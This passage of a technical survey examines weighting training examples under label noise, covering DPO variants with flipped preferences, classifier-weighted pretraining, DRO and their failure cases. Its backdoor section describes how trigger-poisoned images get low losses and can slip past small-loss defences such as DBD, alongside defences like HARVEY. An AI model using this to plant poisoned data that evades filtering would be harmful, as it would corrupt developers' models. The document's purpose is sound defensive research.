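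| Learned, 60% threshold | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 | 40.6 |
| Learned, 70% threshold | 50.9 | 60.9 | 52.6 | 68.0 | 65.4 | 39.3 |

At the 60% threshold, learning the weight raised the win rate on summaries by 6.6 points with 20% of preferences flipped and by 11.8 points with 40% flipped, but made no difference with 30% flipped. On dialogue, the gain was 10.1 points with 30% flipped and about 3 points or less with 20% or 40% flipped.

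With 800 prompts, a win rate of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 points. The margin for the difference between two methods is up to 4.8 points, or less if both methods tend to win on the same prompts. Three of the six gains exceed 4.8 points. But these margins account only for the choice of prompts, not for variation between training runs. Qu and colleagues report one run per setting, all with the same random seed, and a second run could differ by several points. The fixed weight and Dr. DPO give a rough idea of this variation, because at β′ = 1 they differ only in normalisation, yet their win rates are up to 3.3 points apart.

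The threshold matters even more. On summaries with 20% flips, the win rate ranged from 50.9% to 61.6% depending on the threshold, and the learned weight beat the fixed one only at 60%. The 60% threshold was chosen after comparing these results, and the paper describes no separate validation set, so the reported gains probably include some selection bias. The advantage on summaries with 40% flips and on dialogue with 30% is more credible because the learned weight was ahead at all three thresholds, although at the 70% threshold it led by only 3.2 points on summaries and 1.5 on dialogue.

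### Did the weights find the flipped pairs?

The researchers knew which labels they had flipped, so they could compare the average learned weights of flipped and unflipped pairs. The last column shows the flipped pairs' share of the total weight, calculated from those averages.

| Data and flip rate | Mean weight, unflipped | Mean weight, flipped | Gap | Flipped share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
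| Summaries, 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 10% |
| Summaries, 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 20% |
| Summaries, 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 33% |
| Dialogue, 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 15% |
| Dialogue, 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 24% |
| Dialogue, 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 39% |

On dialogue with 40% of pairs flipped, the weights barely distinguished flipped from unflipped pairs, and flipped pairs still held 39% of the total weight. The model nevertheless beat standard DPO more than twice as often as it lost, a gain that finding the flipped pairs can hardly explain. The size of the gains doesn't follow the quality of the weights either. The highest win rate, 74%, came on dialogue with 30% of pairs flipped, where weighting reduced their share of the total weight only from 30% to 24%.

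Some of the benefit may come from giving less weight to every pair whose label the model assigns a low probability, whether or not that label is wrong. This would limit how far training moves the model from its starting point. A run with shuffled weights would help test this explanation, but the paper doesn't include one.

The dialogue labels may also have been noisier than stated. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise levels of 20% to 40% in preference data. If a quarter of the original dialogue labels were already wrong, flipping another 40% at random would leave 45% wrong, close to the 50% expected by chance.

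Even a perfect model of the raters could not identify every flip. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped. If 90% of raters agree on a pair, a label for the majority's choice has a 0.97 probability of being unflipped, and a label against it has a 0.31 probability. If only 60% agree, the probabilities are 0.86 and 0.73, so both labels deserve similar weights. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) prove in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that if flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely beforehand, the best possible detector with one label per pair errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true log-odds. This error rate is 10% at 90% agreement and 40% at 60% agreement.

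### Repeated runs and natural labels

RW-DPO, the method of Luo and colleagues, gives each preference pair a reliability weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of 0.5 gives the pair no influence, and anything lower pulls the model towards the reversed preference. The weight stays at exactly 1 when the model's preference matches the label, and drops only when the model's preference opposes the label strongly enough. Luo and colleagues repeated their training runs with three random seeds. In the language-model runs, the suspect pairs kept weights above 0.5, so the method reduced their influence without reversing their labels.

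They compared it with PLC-DPO, which Cho, Ahn and Yun had introduced two months earlier in *PLC-DPO* (2026). PLC-DPO standardises the margins and uses them to divide each pair's influence among three cases: the label is right, the label is reversed, or the two responses are about equally good. It combines a loss for each case, so it partly corrects labels as well as weighting them.

The tests fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 pairs for two passes. On 2,000 prompts, a separate reward model compared its answers with those of a DPO model trained on unflipped labels. Ties count as half a win, so 50% means equal quality. The last two rows show the share of each method's corrections that fell on flipped pairs.

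| | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, win rate | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO, win rate | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO, win rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO, win rate | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO, win rate | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| PLC-DPO, corrections on flipped pairs | – | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| RW-DPO, corrections on flipped pairs | – | 26% | 43% | 51% |

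PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than random corrections would have, while RW-DPO's did so 1.7 to 2.6 times as often as random. RW-DPO still flagged only about 30% of the flips, along with 11% to 13% of the unflipped pairs. Despite this difference, the two methods had almost the same win rates, with standard deviations of up to 2.9 points between seeds. Both also beat DPO when there were no artificial flips. A better policy is therefore not evidence that a method found the wrong labels, as was also true on dialogue in the PACMR-DPO experiments.

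Better targeting did help slightly in Luo and colleagues' simulations, where a simple linear model generated the preferences. When only clear-cut pairs were flipped, 91% of RW-DPO's flags were correct, compared with 35% of PLC-DPO's, and RW-DPO estimated the preference direction somewhat more accurately. A language model's margins separate flipped pairs from unflipped ones much less well.

The language-model experiments with artificial errors all used random flips, but real errors tend to follow patterns, such as a bias raters may have towards longer or more confident answers. If a model learns such a bias, its predictions will match the biased labels, and a score based on its margin will mark those labels as reliable. Experiments with random flips can't reveal this problem. Both base models are also small or old (Llama-2 dates from 2023), and a stronger model might detect flips better or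 pick up the raters' biases faster.

Cho and colleagues tested several methods without flipping any labels, which gives some evidence of how they perform on natural labels. Averaged over three base models on UltraFeedback, the dataset used for training, the win rates against DPO were 48.2% for cDPO, 48.4% for rDPO, 49.2% for Dr. DPO, 54.7% for ROPO and 56.0% for PLC-DPO. Dr. DPO's simple exponential weight, which did well under random flips, brought no gain here. ROPO combines a noise-resistant loss with repeated filtering, so its result doesn't separate the effect of weighting from that of filtering.

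### Weighting text by a classifier

Language models also learn from ordinary text, some of which is harmful or of poor quality. In that case a separate classifier can supply the score, so the weights don't depend on the beliefs of the model in training. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) set up a direct comparison of ways to use such a score, which it calls a reward:

- Filtering drops every document whose average reward falls below a threshold.
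- Conditional training keeps all the text but inserts control tokens that mark its properties, so the model can learn from bad text without treating it as good.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies the loss on each segment by a weight proportional to the exponential of its reward. A variant first subtracts an estimate of the reward expected at that point in the text.
- Unlikelihood training raises the probability of segments above a threshold and lowers that of the others.

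The exponential weight is one of the monotone maps described earlier. Segments with rewards of 0, −1 and −3 get relative weights of 1, 0.37 and 0.05. If the reward were the logarithm of the clean probability, the weight would equal the clean probability. Weighting gives the model no label showing why a segment counts for less, so harmful text at a weight of 0.05 still trains the model to produce such text, only more slowly. A control token provides that label, which lets the developer prompt the model for harmless text.

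The comparison varies both the treatment and the level at which the threshold applies. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which describes the same methods, points out that filtering applies its threshold to whole documents while conditional training applies it to tokens. Suppose one segment in ten is toxic and the document's average reward still passes the threshold. The filter keeps the toxic segment unmarked, but conditional training marks it. A difference between the two methods could therefore come from either the finer scoring or the choice between deleting and labelling. To isolate that choice, an experiment would have to filter, label and weight the same segments, using the same classifier scores.

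## Failure cases: when the wrong examples gain weight

A detector's mistakes do more harm when they have a common cause, because they then raise the weight of one kind of corrupted example or lower the weight of one kind of clean example. If the mistakes were random, the clean examples that were down-weighted would resemble the ones that were kept, and training would lose little.

### Wrong labels that follow a rule

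Most detectors assume that wrong labels are harder to learn than right ones, which is false when the errors follow a pattern in the inputs. In the two-class example where 60% of the labels on blurred photographs are wrong, a classifier that has learned the pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4. The wrong labels therefore have a lower loss, 0.51 compared with 0.92. If each example's weight is the classifier's probability for its label, wrong labels hold 69% of the weight on blurred photographs, up from 60% under equal weighting.

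*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* tested several methods on realistic label errors. The researchers trained a classifier on clean medical images and drew the wrong labels mostly from the classes it rated as plausible alternatives. One method, Co-teaching, trains two networks, each of which picks the examples with the smallest losses in a batch for the other to train on. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, Co-teaching reached 86.5% accuracy with half the labels wrong, compared with 56.5% for ordinary training. With 90% wrong, both were about 15% accurate, because the networks soon fitted the wrong labels, whose losses then became small too.

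At moderate noise, Co-teaching also selected many mislabelled images with low losses. This happened on DermaMNIST, which has 7,008 training images of skin lesions in seven classes, when 20% of the labels were wrong. Co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labelled images of the largest class, but it classified that class no better than ordinary training did.

Developers often ask people to check the most suspect examples, but this can't reveal bad examples that received high weights. Sampling examples with probability proportional to their weights works better. If these bad examples hold 2% of the total weight, 150 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one. Several similar errors in the sample would suggest a common cause.

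The remedy is information from outside the suspect labels, such as a trusted set, a corrected labelling rule, or a detector built for the specific corruption. Majidi and colleagues, for example, used a sharpness measure for blurred images. A trusted set helps only if it contains enough examples of the pattern. If the pattern affects 0.5% of inputs, a random trusted set of 500 examples will contain only about two or three cases. If the people checking the trusted set share the original raters' bias, they will also approve the wrong labels.

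### Planted examples that are easy to learn

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images and usually changes their labels to a target class. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary images but predicts the target class whenever the trigger appears. The attack works only if the network learns the trigger easily, so the altered images tend to have low losses.

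*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) tested nine attacks, each of which poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the average loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. This loss fell faster for attacks that succeeded more often.

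A rule that favours small losses can therefore raise the proportion of poisoned examples in the data it selects. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, measured this for DBD, a defence that treats poisoned images as label noise and trusts half of the data. The table shows the percentage of poisoned images among those each method kept. Each of the five attacks poisoned 10% of the training set. HARVEY is the paper's own method.

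| Attack | DBD, CIFAR-10 | DBD, Tiny-ImageNet | HARVEY, CIFAR-10 | HARVEY, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.9 | 19.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trojan | 8.9 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Blend | 11.6 | 19.9 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| IAB | 11.6 | 19.9 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| WaNet | 2.8 | 19.2 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, DBD discarded half of the data but less than 5% of the poisoned images, so the poisoned share almost doubled. The attacks then succeeded on every test image with the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the results depended on the attack, and DBD removed most of the poisoned images against BadNets and WaNet.

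*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018) reports that small-loss selection removed most of the planted images when they made up 5% of the target class, but only if each round of training stopped early. With ten equal classes, 5% of one class is about 0.5% of the data. Li and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned images falls more slowly when there are fewer of them, so the network had probably not learned the trigger by the time training stopped.

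A cluster of examples that share a label and have almost no loss after one or two passes may indicate poisoning. The check has to happen early because many clean examples also have low losses after about 20 passes. Deleting the low-loss examples is not enough, because some poisoned images have high losses and two of the attacks still worked with only 50 or 100 poisoned images.

HARVEY trains a reference model to recognise the poison. It starts with the half of the data with the lowest losses, then repeatedly trains the model on the suspected poison and makes it unlearn the rest. This widens the gap in loss between the two groups. Attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time afterwards. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, HARVEY removed all 5,000 poisoned images along with about 4,000 clean ones, and test accuracy was 93.3%, compared with 93.8% without any defence.

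*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) also reverses the usual rule by keeping the examples whose predictions remain most uncertain. It averages the uncertainty over many passes because the gap between poisoned and clean images shrinks late in training and selections from a single pass were unstable.

When a data set contains both planted examples and ordinary wrong labels, reversing the rule to keep uncertain examples may also keep the wrong labels, which tend to have high losses and uncertain predictions. No monotone map of the loss can give low weights to both groups and high weights to the clean examples whose losses fall between theirs. A developer would need two separate scores, one for each kind of corruption.

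### Rare classes and hard cases

Clean examples can also lose weight to other clean examples. Suppose all labels in a data set are right, but a class with 10% of the examples is hard to learn, so its members get a weight of 0.4 while all others get 1. The class's share of the total weight falls to

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 1) = 4.3%.

Normalising the weights to an average of 1 raises the majority's weight to 1.06 and leaves the minority's at 0.43. The overall effective sample size is still 96% of the number of examples, so it barely reflects the minority's low weight.

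The outcome was more extreme on DermaMNIST. With 20% wrong labels, Co-teaching discarded every clean image of two small classes early in training, and its accuracy on those classes was zero. Clean images in these classes had higher losses than most of the mislabelled images. Its overall accuracy over the last five passes was 73.1%, compared with 80.0% for ordinary training. With 50% wrong labels, Co-teaching was more accurate overall (65.7% against 55.4%), but still did worse than ordinary training on most classes other than the largest.

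The researchers also made an unbalanced version of PathMNIST, in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. On the original data with 20% wrong labels, Co-teaching beat ordinary training in every class. On the unbalanced version, it again had higher overall accuracy than ordinary training (87.6% against 82.5%), but it was less accurate on the small classes. The imbalance is the likely cause, since the images came from the same source.

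Overall accuracy can thus rise while the small classes get worse. Each class's weight share and its accuracy on checked labels would reveal the problem. Calibrating the classifier brought deletion rates in small classes close to the average in the filtering experiments by Chibane and colleagues. Another remedy is to compare examples only with others of the same class:

- Patel and Sastry (2021), in *Adaptive Sample Selection for Robust Learning under Label Noise*, set a threshold for each class in each batch. An example passes if the probability of its label is at least one standard deviation above the average for its class.
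- *Dynamical Label Augmentation and Calibration for Noisy Electronic Health Records* (2025) fits a separate two-component mixture to the losses of each class.
- *Imbalanced Medical Image Segmentation with Pixel-dependent Noisy Labels* (2025) uses a higher threshold for large classes than for small ones. On images of surgical instruments, its selection raised the share of correct labels most in the classes with the fewest pixels.

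Separate thresholds also help when one class has more wrong labels than another. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) sorts telescope detections into real events and artefacts. Most of its wrong labels are in the artefact class, so selecting across the whole batch may discard useful examples of real events.

Small samples limit these remedies. If a batch contains only one example of a class, Patel and Sastry's threshold equals that example's own probability, so the example always passes, even if its label is wrong. With two examples, the one with the higher probability always passes. A two-component mixture can fail in a class without any errors, because it can still split the losses into a low and a high group. The high group then consists of hard but clean examples.

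Restoring a class's total weight doesn't restore its variety. If a detector gives a weight of 1 to ten easy examples in a class of 100 and 0 to the rest, multiplying the weights by ten restores the total, but the effective sample size is still 10. The original total may also be the wrong target, because it includes mislabelled examples. If 5% of 9,000 majority examples carry the label of a minority class with 1,000 correctly labelled members, 31% of the examples with that label are mislabelled.

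CDR, another method in the medical benchmark, restricts the parameters that a network can use to fit wrong labels and does not select examples. It beat ordinary training in every class of DermaMNIST and of the unbalanced PathMNIST when 20% of labels were wrong, but its accuracy fell in every class of DermaMNIST when 50% were wrong.

### Scores that confirm themselves

When a model's own predictions set the weights of its training data, each round of training can reinforce the previous round's mistakes. In the blurred-photograph example, weighting raised the share of wrong labels from 60% to 69%. If a new classifier learns these weighted proportions and its probabilities become the next weights, the share rises to 77%, then to 84% in the following round. Each round multiplies the odds of the wrong label by 1.5.

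In that example the wrong labels were already in the majority. With sharper weights, even a wrong minority can win. Consider a group of similar bird photographs that all get the same prediction. A share π of them carries the label "bird" and the rest carry "dog". If the model gives "bird" a probability p, and w(p) is the weight for a label with probability p, the weighted gradient pushes the model towards "bird" in proportion to

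π × w(p) × (1 − p) − (1 − π) × w(1 − p) × p.

For w(p) = p², this equals p(1 − p)(p + π − 1), which is positive only if p > 1 − π, so the direction of training depends on the model's starting prediction as well as the labels. The table shows what happens when 70% of the labels are right but the model begins with a probability of only 0.2 for "bird".

| Sample weight | Condition for moving towards "bird" | Final probability of "bird" |
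|---|---|---|
| 1 | p below π | 0.7 |
| p | π above 0.5 | 1 |
| p² | p above 1 − π | 0 |
| 1 if p exceeds 0.5, otherwise 0 | p above 0.5 | 0 |

A filter or a sharp map can therefore make an early mistake permanent, even though most of the labels contradict it. In practice, other photographs also influence the prediction and may correct the mistake first.

In the medical benchmark, this kind of feedback occurred in DISC, which selects examples by the model's confidence and adjusts its threshold during training. On PathMNIST, once the network had fitted some wrong labels, its confidence in them rose above the threshold and the mislabeled examples entered the supposedly clean set. On DermaMNIST, fitting wrong labels early lowered the network's confidence in correct ones, so DISC used fewer clean examples as training went on. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) also warns that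 errors in small-loss selection may accumulate, especially for ambiguous examples.

*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) describes a search for the subset of the data that is easiest to learn from a random part of itself. The paper proves that if training on clean examples never helps with poisoned ones, or vice versa, the smallest subset with the lowest error is either entirely clean or entirely poisoned. The search repeatedly trains a model and keeps the examples with the lowest losses, so it can end up with either group. To identify the clean data, the method trains a model on each subset it finds, and the models vote on the other subsets, with larger subsets counting for more. This reduced the attack's success rate to below 1% in 134 of 165 tests, but it relies on most of the data being clean.

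Training twice from different random starting points and comparing the lists of low-weight examples can reveal feedback. If the lists differ a lot, the weights partly reflect chance events early in training. Agreement is less informative, because both runs can make the same mistake about a rare class or a planted trigger.

Three remedies separate the score from the model in training, and each leaves some mistakes in place.

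Scoring each example with a model trained on the other folds keeps the model from memorising that example's label, but these held-out scores generally did not improve detectors in the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues. *LaplaceConfidence* (2023) describes INCV, which selects clean examples by cross-validation in every round and then applies Co-teaching. Held-out scores don't expose a labelling rule or a backdoor trigger that occurs in every fold, because the model learns it from the other folds. Holding out data also shrinks the training set, which hurts rare classes most.

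**A second network.** In Co-teaching, the two networks start from different random parameters, so they can initially correct each other's chance mistakes. Sheng, Sun and colleagues point out in *CA2C* that such networks become more alike during training until this benefit disappears. Co-teaching+ tries to prevent this by training only on examples where the two networks disagree, but it did worse than Co-teaching on DermaMNIST at 20% noise (66.9% against 73.1%). CA2C gives the networks different tasks. One learns from a short list of possible labels for each example and the other from labels that are probably wrong, and each network supplies the other's lists. Even networks trained differently can both do poorly on rare classes, because both see few examples of them.

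**Weights frozen after an early phase.** Early in training, a network has memorised few individual wrong labels, so loss is better at detecting them. In *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025), the loss's best F-score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.49 after ten passes to 0.29 after 60 on CIFAR-10 with 40% example-dependent noise. Freezing the weights before the signal from a trusted set fades would also avoid the late drift that Zhang and colleagues found with such a set. But an early freeze makes two other failures permanent, because rare classes have high losses at that stage and planted examples already have low ones.

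The same 2025 paper counts how often the model's prediction disagreed with an example's label over the whole of training. This count remained useful after the network had fitted the wrong labels, so it reduces the effect of memorisation. But hard clean examples also collect many disagreements, so the count doesn't protect rare classes.

### Raising the weight of high-loss examples

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) deliberately does the opposite of this kind of weighting, aiming to keep a model from neglecting small groups. It minimises the largest weighted loss that any allowed set of weights can produce. The problem is the same as Kumar and Amid's constrained reweighting, except that the weights maximise the loss. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/λ) instead of exp(−ℓ/λ). For three photographs with losses of 0.05, 1.2 and 3.9 and λ = 1,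 DRO gives shares of 2%, 6% and 92%, whereas the earlier rule gave most of the weight to the first photograph.

A high loss can mean that an example belongs to a neglected group or that its label is wrong, and DRO increases its weight in both cases. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found that DRO did relatively poorly and was severely unstable on large real data sets, and they identified its sensitivity to outliers as one direct cause. A 2026 paper on predicting survival times, *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, makes the same criticism of DRO methods that reweight high-loss examples.

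As a remedy, Zhai and colleagues propose DORO, which first sets aside the examples with the highest losses, based on an assumed share of outliers, and then applies DRO to the rest. In their experiments, this improved performance and stability. The method depends on the outliers having higher losses than the neglected group.

Suppose a dataset of 1,000 examples contains 50 correctly labelled examples from a neglected group, 100 mislabelled examples, and 850 others with low losses. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a common form of DRO, trains only on the examples with the highest losses, here the top 10%. DORO first drops the top 10%, then trains on the top 10% of the remaining 900. The table shows each group's share of the total weight.

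| | Neglected group | Mislabelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5% | 10% |
| CVaR, mislabelled examples have the highest losses | 0% | 100% |
| DORO, mislabelled examples have the highest losses | 56% | 0% |
| CVaR, neglected group has the highest losses | 50% | 50% |
| DORO, neglected group has the highest losses | 0% | 56% |

In the last row, DORO removes the entire group that DRO was meant to help. This order of losses can occur in practice. On DermaMNIST, clean images in two small classes had higher losses than most mislabelled ones. A developer can detect the problem by checking the labels of a sample of the highest-weighted examples. If wrong labels are more common there than in a random sample, the method is emphasising errors.

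Group DRO raises the weight of entire groups with a high average loss instead of weighting examples individually. The developer has to know the groups, and a group with many wrong labels will also have a high average loss. On the blurred photographs, for example, Group DRO could increase the weight of a group in which 60% of the labels are wrong.

Upweighting an underrepresented group is compatible with removing corrupted examples if the two adjustments use different information. A clean example from the group should get a weight above 1, while a corrupted one should get 0. Group membership can determine the first adjustment, and the clean probability within the group can determine the second. The loss alone can't determine both. *Contextures* (2025) adds that DRO, like other sample weights, may have little effect on the final model without safeguards such as early stopping, so removing the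 outliers doesn't guarantee that the neglected group will benefit.

### Which failures a cap can limit

CVaR already caps each example's weight. Training on the worst 10% of examples gives each of them ten times the average weight, and no example can get more. Among 1,000 examples, one mislabelled example can therefore have at most 1% of the total weight, but 100 mislabelled examples can have all of it. A cap limits the damage from a few extreme weights, as in the earlier example of ten photographs with weights of 50, but it protects less as the number of wrongly favoured examples grows.

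A cap does almost nothing against systematic label errors, because each mislabeled example has an ordinary weight. If these examples make up 10% of the data and the cap is 1.25 times the average weight, they can still account for 12.5% of the total weight. Planted examples can do harm with an even smaller share. The backdoor attacks that worked with 50 or 100 images did so in ordinary training, where every weight is 1, so a cap above 1 would not have stopped them.

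For the minority class with weights of 0.4, a cap would have to be as low as 0.4 to restore its 10% share, which would make all the weights equal, as in ordinary training. A floor can protect the class while preserving more of the distinction between clean and corrupted examples, but it gives corrupted examples more weight. A cap also doesn't stop feedback when the weights are probabilities, since they never exceed 1.

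A developer can limit a large group's influence only by capping its total weight, which requires identifying the group by its class, source or labelling rule. This cap also reduces the influence of the group's clean examples, so someone should check a sample of the group's labels before applying it.
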